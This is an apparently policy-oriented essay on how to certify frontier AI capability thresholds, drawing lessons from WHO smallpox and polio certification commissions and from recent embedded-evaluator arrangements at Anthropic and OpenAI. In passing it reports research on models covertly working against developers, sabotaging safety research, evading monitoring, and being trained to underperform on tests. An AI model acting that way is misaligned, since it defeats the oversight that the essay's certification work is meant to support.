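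A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, for example a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model contributes to a mass-casualty attack. Such limits address harm directly, and regulators of nuclear power and aviation use them. To apply one to AI, though, a certifier would have to estimate how many people want to carry out such an attack, how many of them would use the model, and how often they would succeed. One participant in the consultation objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

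Capability thresholds cover only what the model can do and leave out the attackers. This is easier, but still hard because the tests are unreliable. Experts outside the private sector agreed strongly that the limits of current tests make such thresholds difficult to set and apply, averaging 1.46 on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Private-sector experts agreed less strongly, averaging 0.67.

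Computing power is much easier to check. A training compute threshold is a limit on the number of calculations used to train a model, and an auditor can verify that number from records. A developer also knows roughly what the number will be before training begins, so a regulator can act early. But computing power is a poor guide to danger, and it becomes a worse one as developers learn to get more from the same hardware. A limit set too low catches many harmless models, and one set too high becomes what one survey respondent called "a decorative measure". The experts disagreed more about whether to define any thresholds by computing power than about any other statement in the survey.

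Most people in the consultation who discussed compute thresholds wanted to combine them with other kinds of threshold. One sensible combination is to use compute to determine which models need testing, and capability to determine what follows. OpenAI already separates the two. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal compliance, relies on compute thresholds set by legislators, while its Preparedness Framework does not.

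The remaining option is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that a certifier can run again. But benchmarks saturate, meaning that models come to answer nearly everything correctly. Suppose a policy sets its threshold at 90% on a biology exam. Once every new model scores 97%, all of them cross the threshold, and the exam can no longer distinguish a model with a good student's knowledge from one with a weapons expert's. Switching to a harder exam in effect sets a new threshold. Developers can also train models for a test they know about, deliberately or because the questions leak into the training data. Respondents raised this problem too, calling it Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. A benchmark is therefore most useful as an early filter for models far from the threshold.

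### The proposal to limit superintelligence

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a number that it hoped all developers could share. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads a text of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. OpenAI reports the logarithm:

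log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

A lower value means better prediction. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. It also reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these values use natural logarithms, a model scoring 0.99 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and a model scoring 0.76 as if among 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

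Eight days later, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, built on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and loosen those limits as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They argued that the rules must be shared so that careful companies don't fall behind.

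The essay has a measure but not yet a threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They did write that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. That criterion is reasonable, but perplexity doesn't measure how well people can monitor a model, and nobody has shown at what score monitoring would fail. A perplexity score also doesn't compare a model with people, although the proposed limits are supposed to be relative to them.

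Perplexity would also be awkward to certify. OpenAI measured its scores on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Keeping the test private stops the text from leaking into other companies' training data, but outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing the scores but points out that models from different developers divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. His more serious objection is that perplexity reflects only pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering,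 so a limit on perplexity would have missed it.

Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the essay as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He is right that nobody could break the proposed limits as written, but the dismissal seems too harsh, because OpenAI presents the essay as a starting point and publishing the scores gave competitors useful information.

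Even the word "superintelligence" has become less useful for setting a threshold. In September a US executive order defined "Super Intelligence" to cover everything that people already called AI. Bello (2026) objected in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* that if every system is superintelligent, the word can't mark the point at which stronger systems need closer checks. AGI has a similar problem as a contract term. A threshold that relies on such a label needs its own definition, because the label's meaning may change after the text is written.

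### Who should write it

Few experts want developers to write the thresholds alone. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people to a survey, and 166 took part, mostly from a network that advises the OECD. Having AI companies alone set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements. Having companies set them for now and governments later scored −1.03, and having governments alone set them scored −0.42. Panels of stakeholders were the most popular of the five options.

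Respondents agreed most strongly (1.56) that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold, and next most strongly (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. They were much less sure that thresholds should be numerical, and about a third neither agreed nor disagreed. Wanting outside verification is compatible with being unsure about numerical thresholds. The only important number in WHO's definition of eradication was two years, which the committee chose somewhat arbitrarily. Outsiders could verify whether the definition had been met because it referred to something they could see.

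The survey is two years old, and it may have nudged respondents towards thresholds, since it had no direct question about whether they were a good idea. Its results also leave a practical problem, because a panel of companies, governments and campaigners may agree on a word like "meaningful" only because each member can read it differently. It would help if the panel decided how much danger is acceptable and testing specialists then turned its answer into a criterion before anyone knew which models would meet it.

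### Rewriting a vague threshold

In April 2025 OpenAI redefined its "High" level, in general terms, as a capability that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm". That phrase, from OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, would cover a search engine. The company's version for biology is much better, since it specifies novices, known threats and the tools of 2021, but it still depends on how much help is "meaningful". A testable version might read as follows, with numbers that are only illustrations:

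- **Observation:** A model crosses the threshold if it raises the share of novices who complete a set of laboratory tasks by at least 20 percentage points. The tasks use a harmless organism and stand in for the main steps of producing a known biological agent.
- **Conditions:** The certifier recruits 200 people with a science degree and no further laboratory training, and assigns half of them at random to work with the model.
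- **Tools and effort:** Participants have eight weeks. They use a version of the model without safeguards, together with the best tools that the developer and an outside team can provide.
- **Baseline:** The other half use the internet and textbooks, but no AI model released after 2021.
- **Date:** The certifier reports within four months of receiving the model. The finding covers that model with those tools, and lapses after six months.

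The rule also has to specify what happens when the result is unclear, which will be often. Suppose that 10% of the people without the model succeed. With 100 people in each group, the usual 95% margin of error would let the certifier rule out a 20-point effect only if the observed difference was about 10 points or less, and confirm one only if it was about 31 or more. Anything in between would have to count as "cannot rule out". Four times as many participants would narrow that range to roughly 15 to 25 points. The developer has a reason to pay for a larger trial if the safeguards apply throughout the uncertain range, and a reason to keep the trial small if they don't.

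Two certifiers could apply this version and expect to agree, which they could not do with the word "meaningful". But it is narrower than the original. It leaves out help with obtaining materials, avoiding detection or releasing the agent, so a model that was useful mainly for those steps would pass. It covers only eight weeks of work, while a determined attacker might take a year. The 20-point threshold is also a guess about what society should tolerate. A much smaller effect could do more harm than a 20-point one if millions of people had access to the model.

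It would also take up most of the ten weeks between Anthropic's last two releases, even if recruitment were instant. Developers could train their models to be unhelpful only on the stand-in tasks. The certifier could prevent this by keeping the tasks secret, but then the public could not judge whether the tasks were any good.

The policy could avoid some of this loss by keeping OpenAI's broader sentence as a statement of purpose and letting the certifier report that a model did not meet the criterion but seemed dangerous in a way the criterion did not cover. The developer or a regulator would then have to respond publicly, and the certifier would not have to stretch the definition. The Global Commission had to interpret a clause about importations to deal with Birmingham, even though doctors had known the virus's behaviour for centuries.

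## Choosing certifiers who have no stake in the result

A certifier has to use some judgment in applying even a well-written threshold, as smallpox certifiers did after the Birmingham outbreak. A developer that could choose its own certifier would therefore have considerable control over the verdict. WHO learned how to choose smallpox certifiers partly from making a poor choice the first time.

### What went wrong in South America

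WHO's procedure for certifying countries free of malaria relied on WHO's own people. Each certification team included a member of WHO's expert committee on malaria, plus staff or consultants from the WHO regional office. Experts from the country being assessed briefed the team but could not join it.

The first smallpox commission, which assessed South America in August 1973, lacked even that separation. *The Certification of Eradication* recounts that the Brazilian government insisted that its secretary of public health, Alfredo Bica, chair the commission, although Brazil was the main country under review. Several of the five members had worked on the eradication programme in South America. They examined the records in "a rather cursory and superficial manner", certified the continent free of smallpox, and advised it to keep vaccinating as before. WHO's historians took this advice as a sign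 that the members had not understood what they had certified. That seems a little harsh, since a traveller could still have brought the disease from Asia or Africa.

The verdict was correct, but a commission that looked so briefly might have reached it even if smallpox had still been spreading in some remote part of the Amazon basin, so its approval added little to the governments' own claims. The members' ties were one problem. Another was that WHO's smallpox unit, which coordinated the campaign from Geneva, had failed to give them a detailed plan of action. WHO corrected both problems before the next commission met, so it is hard to tell how much of the later improvement came from choosing different people.

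### The rules from Indonesia onwards

The next commission went to Indonesia in April 1974 under an American chairman, Paul Wehrle. After the South American commission, WHO never again let a national of a country under review take the chair. It also asked the governments of Australia and Malaysia to nominate members, because those countries were among the most likely to import smallpox if Indonesia still had it. Both nominees arrived with strong doubts. One had heard rumours of cases in northern Sumatra, and the other thought that people were almost certainly catching smallpox in the slums of Jakarta. The smallpox unit welcomed their doubts because it thought other countries would find the verdict more convincing if the evidence persuaded these two.

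WHO was looking for experts with a reason to get the answer right, which is slightly different from neutrality. A neutral expert loses nothing by being wrong, but Australia and Malaysia would have suffered from a mistaken finding that smallpox was gone, so their nominees had good reason to look hard. They had less reason to worry about wrongly concluding that smallpox remained. A commission made up only of neighbours might have been impossible to satisfy, and WHO mixed them with experts from further away.

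After much debate, WHO let one senior Indonesian health official join the commission as an ordinary member. Later commissions included nationals only in special circumstances. For example, an Indian military doctor served on India's commission because foreigners could not enter some of the areas it had to cover. WHO also looked for people whose governments respected their judgment, and tried to choose them from as many countries as possible so that many governments would hear about the work from someone they trusted. In all, 76 experts from 48 countries served.

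WHO also kept its own staff off the commissions, although it had let them assess countries for malaria. A mistake about malaria did mostly local damage, but every country would stop vaccinating if smallpox were wrongly declared eradicated. *The Certification of Eradication* concedes that however objective WHO's staff were, other scientists "would be justified in questioning that objectivity". The same reasoning suggests that an AI developer's own finding may be good enough for deciding how to run its laboratories, but that an outside certifier is needed when governments and customers will drop precautions because of the result.

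However, WHO withdrew only partly. Its smallpox unit decided when a country was ready for a visit, helped choose the commissioners, and drafted the Global Commission's final report. Donald Henderson, who had led the unit until February 1977, then sat on the Global Commission and helped judge whether his own campaign had succeeded. Before Wehrle chaired the Indonesian commission, he had visited the country to find weaknesses in its surveillance and help plan how to collect the evidence he thought necessary. This saved time, but it also gave him some stake in finding the search adequate. An evaluator who helps a developer design its tests and later certifies the results would have a similar stake.

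The rules failed almost completely in Bhutan. *International Health and the Limits of its Global Influence* (Bhattacharya, 2013) uses WHO's archives to reconstruct how the country obtained its certificate in 1977. India, which controlled Bhutan's foreign relations, dictated who sat on the commission. The head of the Indian armed forces' medical services chaired it. Two Indian epidemiologists accompanied him, and two Bhutanese officials were assigned to the commission. All four had been running the surveillance campaign that the commission was there to assess. Nobody declared a conflict of interest, and WHO did not ask anyone to. WHO's official history lists the members for India and Bhutan together, which gives the impression that the foreign experts who assessed India had also assessed Bhutan.

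Bhutan was free of smallpox, so this verdict was also correct. But Brazil and India both got their way because WHO could not certify a country without its government's cooperation. A certifier that depends on the cooperation of a developer or its home government is open to the same pressure.

### Polio's three tiers

The polio campaign turned these temporary commissions into a permanent structure, described in *National, Regional and Global Certification Bodies for Polio Eradication* (Datta, Tangermann and colleagues, 2017). A national committee in each country reviews the evidence but cannot certify anything itself. It reports to one of six regional commissions, which can certify its region. Once all six regions are certified, a global commission can certify the world.

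Datta and colleagues, who include a chair of the global commission, present the structure as independent and credible, but their own description shows two weaknesses. First, national polio programmes appoint the national committees, so the people whose work is under review choose its first reviewers. Second, the global commission consists of the six regional chairs, so every member reviews a report from a commission that he or she leads. Smallpox certification had a similar overlap from 1978, when members of the Global Commission sat on almost all the country commissions. WHO saw this as an advantage because the members got to know the evidence at first hand.

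The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's office for the Americas, has tried to limit the first problem. Under PAHO's *National Certification Committees (NCC) Terms of Reference* (2019), the government appoints the committee in consultation with PAHO. Members cannot be responsible for polio work in their country, and anyone who takes on direct responsibility automatically loses the seat, so nobody can use the rule selectively to remove an awkward member. Members must also declare conflicts of interest, although PAHO was still drafting the form when it issued the rule. Earlier criteria from 1993, reproduced in *The path towards polio eradication over 40 years*, gave outsiders more weight. PAHO and each government appointed the national body jointly and included experts from outside the country.

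At the regional level, the director of the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) appoints the commissioners for three years and can renew their terms. Renewal keeps experienced people, but gives a commissioner who wants to stay a reason not to annoy the director. Smallpox commissioners had less reason to worry about this because each commission was set up to assess particular countries and then disbanded.

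The global commission recently had a chance to show its independence. The partnership that runs the polio campaign, which includes WHO, planned to stop wild poliovirus in its last two strongholds, Afghanistan and Pakistan, during 2026. The commission met in Geneva in November 2025 and concluded that this was "highly unlikely". The Global Commission for Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting* adds that certification could not come before 2029. The commission also wrote that a 2024 Pakistani government strategy had failed, and it criticised the United States and China by name over the security of laboratories that hold the virus. The campaign's funding was falling at the time, and bad news could have made donors more reluctant.

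This is good evidence that the commissioners will contradict the programme in public, but weaker evidence of how they would handle certification, because both countries were still reporting cases and nobody was claiming that polio had gone. A harder test would come after three years without a case, if the programme was short of money and eager to finish and one commissioner suspected that surveillance had missed cases.

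The commission does seem aware of the danger of getting too close to the eradication programme, and its *Report from the Seventeenth Meeting* (2018) records the need to stay independent. At that meeting, the members thought a proposed set of indicators for testing sewage looked appropriate but left approval to the programme's managers. That makes it easier for the commission to find fault with the indicators later, which would have been harder for Wehrle in Indonesia.

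### Seven candidates for AI

Nobody has yet set up a certification commission for AI, but several kinds of organisation could do the work or already do parts of it. The table compares them on what they stand to gain, what they know, who pays them, and who can appoint or remove them.

| Candidate | Stake in the verdict | Competence | Who pays | Who appoints and removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's board | Responsible for the company's success | Can see everything; few testing specialists | The developer | Shareholders, or partly a trust at Anthropic |
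| Paid auditor | Wants the next contract | Strong on procedures, weaker on frontier models | The developer | The developer |
| Non-profit evaluator | Needs continued access; may have a mission to warn | High | Mainly donors | Its own board, but a developer can end its access |
| Government institute | Shares the government's economic and military aims | High if it can recruit; may know state secrets about weapons | Taxpayers | Ministers |
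| Rival developer | Gains if a competitor has to delay | Highest | Itself | Nobody outside the company |
| Customer or insurer | A customer wants the product; an insurer pays for some of the harm | Knows its own risks better than the model | Itself | Its own management |
| International panel | Varies from member to member | Depends on who joins; has no laboratory | Governments | Governments or an international body |

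A board that ruled on its own company's models would repeat the mistake of 1973. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no financial stake, but its trustees aren't testing specialists, so they would be better suited to choosing a certifier than to acting as one.

A paid auditor's independence depends more on who can take its work away than on who provides the money. An auditor with hundreds of clients can lose one without much harm. An auditor whose income came equally from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would lose a third of it by offending any of them, and a reputation for strictness might drive away the other two. Developers could instead pay a compulsory levy into a common fund, and a body they don't control could assign each of them an auditor for a fixed term. The fee should be the same whatever the verdict and however long the work takes, because an auditor who charges by the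 day has a reason to keep finding the evidence unclear.

METR's disagreement with Anthropic over automated research shows that a non-profit evaluator can disagree with a developer. But METR needed Anthropic's permission to see the evidence, and an evaluator that expects to ask for access again next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Donors can also influence an evaluator, especially if they made their fortunes in AI or give money because they fear it.

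Some evaluators' staff have strong views. Ajeya Cotra of METR, for instance, argued publicly that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Under the Indonesian rules, doubting the developer's claim would not be a reason to exclude someone from a panel, and might be a reason to include them. Someone who has already announced the opposite conclusion is a harder case, because changing their mind would be embarrassing. It would be better for that person to present the argument to the panel than to vote on it.

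Government institutes do not need developers' money, and the UK AI Security Institute has shown with the Astra models that it can run demanding tests. But their governments may want AI companies to invest in the country, or want the most capable models for their own armed forces. By the smallpox rule on nationality, an American institute that ruled on an American developer would be like a Brazilian chairing the commission on Brazil. A British institute would be more like the Australian and Malaysian members, since Britain would share the danger from a misjudged model without being the developer's home. It would still need some protection from its own ministers, such as a budget fixed for several years and a director they could dismiss only for misconduct.

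The largest customers of AI developers have interests beyond the safety of what they buy. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI at about 27%, worth some $135 billion, and reports that Microsoft also booked a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic in a single quarter. Smaller customers with no shares in a developer, such as hospitals or power companies that fear cyberattacks, would make better panel members.

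An insurer has money at risk if a model does harm, but only up to the policy's limit. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and a disaster costs $100 billion, the insurer bears 1% of the loss. This gives insurers a weak incentive to be careful about the catastrophes that the highest thresholds are meant to prevent. They are likely to be more useful for common, smaller losses, where they can learn from claims.

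An international panel would most resemble the smallpox commissions. No single government would control it, and members from countries without a leading developer would have the same reason to be sceptical as smallpox commissioners from neighbouring countries. But those countries may have few people who have tested frontier models, and countries with leading developers could demand seats in return for cooperating. The panel would also need others to run the tests, just as the smallpox commissions relied on national staff to do most of the searching for cases.

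None of the seven does well on every count, and the most promising arrangement combines several of them. A non-profit evaluator or a government institute could test the model, and a small panel could then decide whether the evidence meets the criterion. A body outside the developer's control would appoint the panel for a single term, so that no member had to worry about reappointment. Some seats would go to people who would suffer if the panel wrongly decided that the threshold had not been crossed, such as public health officials for a biological weapons threshold.

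### The plan for OpenAI and Anthropic to test each other

Rival developers know the most about testing frontier models, and OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to test each other's. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks in September 2026, and the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) summarised the terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Earlier that year, the two companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to run a series of tests on each other's models for vulnerabilities and possible dangers. Each would have reached the other's models through an application programming interface (API), which software developers use to send requests to a model. The draft covered only models already on sale, and both companies promised not to keep the other's data.

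The companies never carried out the plan. Ehsan, relying on a podcast's account of the reporting, writes that it reached the contract stage and was then "abandoned for unknown reasons". He suggests some possible reasons. Testing would show a competitor where a model fails, and might let it use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. A rival's written warning could also be used in court against a company that released the model anyway. Elon Musk, who runs a competing developer and had proposed something similar, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous".

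The worries about secrets and distillation are real in general, but they fit this draft poorly because paying customers could already send requests to the same models, and the draft ruled out keeping data. Liability seems a more likely obstacle, though nobody involved has confirmed it. The risk of liability would also have helped make the tests worthwhile, since a company that could be sued for ignoring a warning would have a strong reason to act on it.

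Even if the companies had signed, the agreement would have done little to certify thresholds. The draft left out unreleased models, so rivals would have reported their findings only after a developer had decided to release its model, which would be too late for a case like Astra's.

The companies' incentives would have been a problem too. Each could have dismissed a bad result as a competitor's attempt at sabotage. But too much leniency may be the greater danger, because the companies would be testing each other repeatedly. A company that reports that another's model has crossed a threshold can expect equally strict treatment of its own model, and both do better if neither reports a crossing. Ehsan makes the related point that two dominant developers certifying each other could keep smaller competitors out without making anyone much safer.

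The idea still has supporters. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, called it "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) also reported in mid-September that OpenAI was working with both rivals on safety measures. A rival's skill would be easier to trust if someone else decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's testers could try to show that an OpenAI model had crossed one. An independent panel could then repeat any attack that worked, so it would not have to trust Anthropic's motives. The panel should give much less weight to a rival's report that it found nothing.

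### When most qualified people have ties

One objection to strict rules is that hardly anyone would satisfy them. People who understand frontier models well have often worked for a developer, taken its research money, or hope to work for one later. Excluding them all might leave an independent panel that is easy to mislead.

Public health faced the same difficulty and never fully solved it. The people who knew smallpox best had mostly spent their careers fighting it, which is presumably why Henderson sat on the Global Commission. David Salisbury, who chairs both the global and the European polio commissions, once ran England's national immunisation programme, according to WHO's *Members of the Regional Commission for the Certification of Poliovirus Eradication (RCC)* (2018). That job tied him to the field but did not make him responsible for stopping polio in Pakistan. PAHO's rule is roughly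 right because it excludes people who are responsible for the work under review but allows those who have done similar work elsewhere.

The corresponding rule for AI would exclude anyone who works for the developer, owns its shares, or helped to build or test the model. Former employees could serve a few years after leaving, once they had sold any shares. The panel should also bar its members from taking a job with the developer for some time after the verdict, since the hope of a well-paid job can influence people as much as having held one. Each of these rules makes the panel harder to fill. Requiring members only to declare their interests would be easier, but a declaration warns readers of possible bias without reducing it.

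The shortage of experts without ties to AI developers is also worse for some thresholds than for others. To judge whether a model helps novices make a known weapon, a panel needs microbiologists and people who know how to run trials, most of whom have never worked for an AI company. WHO likewise combined virologists with specialists in disease control and health management. The shortage is worst for the threshold on automating AI research, because the people who best understand that work do it for AI developers.

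Experts with a stake in the result can still contribute without voting. Malaria teams relied heavily on briefings from national experts who were not members. The manager of Ethiopia's smallpox programme attended the Global Commission's meetings as an adviser, although the commission was less strict with some others who had run national programmes.

If a panel has to include voting members with ties, it helps if those ties bias them in different directions. Suppose seven people each judge correctly 70% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of them will be right about 87% of the time. If all seven used to work for the same developer and make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 70% of the time. Real panels fall somewhere in between, since even people from different backgrounds read the same evidence and can be misled by it in the same way. For the threshold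 on automated research, a panel of seven might reasonably include two or three recent employees of different developers, as long as none had worked for the developer under review and their votes were published.

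## Securing access, authority and the right to publish

A panel with no ties to a developer can still judge only the evidence it is shown. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which gives them far more evidence than a published system card does. But they have no authority to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and both companies can still cut material from what the evaluators publish.

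### What a smallpox commission could demand

WHO had learned from earlier campaigns, against malaria and against a mosquito that spreads yellow fever, that an outside team could never confirm on its own that a country was free of either. *The Certification of Eradication* explains that outsiders had to start from the government's records and then go into the field to find out how good they were.

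For smallpox, those records took the form of a country report, which followed a set outline:

- how clinics and hospitals routinely reported disease
- special searches for unreported cases, and how supervisors had checked the searchers' work
- surveys of people with pockmarks, where these were useful
- surveillance of chickenpox, which health workers could mistake for mild smallpox
- a register of rumours, listing every suspected case
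- specimens sent to laboratories, with the results
- publicity about reporting cases, and any rewards on offer
- other preparations for the commission's visit

Most of this outline concerns how hard and how well the country had searched for smallpox. Under routine reporting, for example, the government had to compare the number of periodic reports due from clinics with the number that had arrived. A commissioner who saw that one district seldom sent its reports would know to visit that district first.

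Later smallpox commissions owed much of their freedom of access to a precedent set in Indonesia. When the Indonesian commission first met in 1974, Julie Sulianti Saroso, a senior health official and member of the commission, said her country was convinced it was free of smallpox. She invited the other members to "go anywhere, with anyone, and make any inquiries", and the government kept its word.

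WHO could not force a country to admit its teams. It relied on persuasion, on a 1976 World Health Assembly resolution that asked governments for full cooperation, and on money for fuel, vehicle repairs and the search teams' living costs. The commissions also had some leverage, because they could withhold a certificate until the government took specific further steps. A government that refused would have delayed certification for the whole world. An AI developer loses much less by refusing, since it can release a model without a certificate.

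### What an AI certifier would need to see

Anthropic's risk reports are the closest equivalent to a country report, but Anthropic decides what goes into them. A common outline for all developers would make omissions easier to spot. It could cover abandoned tests and alarming results that staff later explained away, much as the rumour register included suspected cases that turned out to be something else.

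A certifier also needs access to the model itself, without its safeguards. If a model refuses to answer questions about pathogens, testers learn little about its capabilities. Access should include models that the company uses only internally, because a model could cross a threshold for automating AI research months before its release.

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm inside the company before release. It adds that many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can inspect by testing a model. In its main example, OpenAI's systems breached Hugging Face, a site that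 hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

Test logs matter because a model can fail when it lacks the ability, refuses the task or has a broken tool, and a score alone does not show which happened. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company provided its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast it was improving. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals regardless of model releases, which suits thresholds that apply inside the company.

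Certifiers would also benefit from talking to staff. Employees "help you find your blind spots", Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). An engineer might mention a test that was left out of the report and that an outsider would not have known to ask about.

Finally, a certifier needs enough computing time to run its own tests, and the developer's best software to run them with. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference in October that better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, and that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

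SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, had something close to the right to "make any inquiries" when it reviewed the section on chemical and biological risks in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of additional material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic's assessment that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk from known weapons and a low but quite uncertain risk from novel ones. Anthropic could have blocked or cut the review. SecureBio was also reviewing a document, so its agreement shows that Anthropic reasoned sensibly from its evidence, but shows less about whether other tests would have given different results.

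### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six people received company hardware and a place to work. They can use roughly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

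The team does not see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' internal design. Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators also work with other companies, a leak would be damaging, and the design seldom matters for judging risk. When it does matter, staff can share it with explicit approval. The agreement also separates the six from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

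春夏冬 describes three tiers into which Anthropic sorts its evaluators. In the lowest tier, Anthropic chooses what to share for a narrow investigation, and the evaluator needs its approval to publish. An evaluator in the middle tier sees more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require it to cut material in certain categories, but the evaluator may say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified. METR is in the top tier, which has similar publication rights and much deeper access. Anthropic makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into one of the categories, so METR's main protection is its right to tell readers what access it had.

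METR's published reviews suggest that Anthropic is willing to hear criticism, but they came out under older terms. On 20 October METR reviewed the part of the August risk report about models acting against the company's intentions. Anthropic could have stopped publication but allowed it without cuts. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do worse, and it doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. It also urged Anthropic to publish four items missing from the public version. Because of these items, METR had rated two ways of sabotaging safety research as more dangerous, and the company's monitoring as weaker, than an outsider would have guessed.

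The study of AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, went less smoothly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic redacted heavily, and METR then published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

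The October terms are an improvement on paper because they let Anthropic insist on cuts only in categories defined in advance, such as passages that reproduce confidential intellectual property. It is unclear whether they would have prevented the removal of much of the November evidence. Anthropic cut that material to avoid helping rival developers, and a broad reading of "confidential" might cover a good deal of it.

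METR can publish its opinion on whether a model has crossed a threshold, as it did for Anthropic's July models, but the opinion has no formal effect.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's plan to embed assessors with employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations, whose tasks differ considerably.

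| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning; a second assessment of its monitoring is planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and resources |
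| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

The assessors are studying alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions) and the safeguards around the model, not deciding whether it has reached a level in the Preparedness Framework. Some of their results should still help a certifier. For instance, if Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests often miss deception, a certifier would have less reason to trust a low score on a capability test.

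Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually clear account of what one of these agreements allows. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw reasoning. It can also read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and documents setting out OpenAI's safety arguments. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for the work. It must approve each member of the team and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got.

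OpenAI's protocols for the programme also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are waiting times before someone moves between a company and its assessor. Goodfire's case illustrates why these are worth having. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI, which seems fair, since its findings go mostly to the researchers whose models it examines. The work may be very useful to them, but it would be a poor basis for certification.

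The rules on talking to employees are more restrictive than Altman's pledge suggested. OpenAI has approved certain employees in advance, and if anyone else approaches Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot read OpenAI's internal messages. It may not publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that OpenAI had dropped a test after a bad result, for example, Apollo could look for the records. If it found none and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. The rule has some justification, because a casual remark may be mistaken, but it also gives OpenAI a say over evidence that only its employees can provide.

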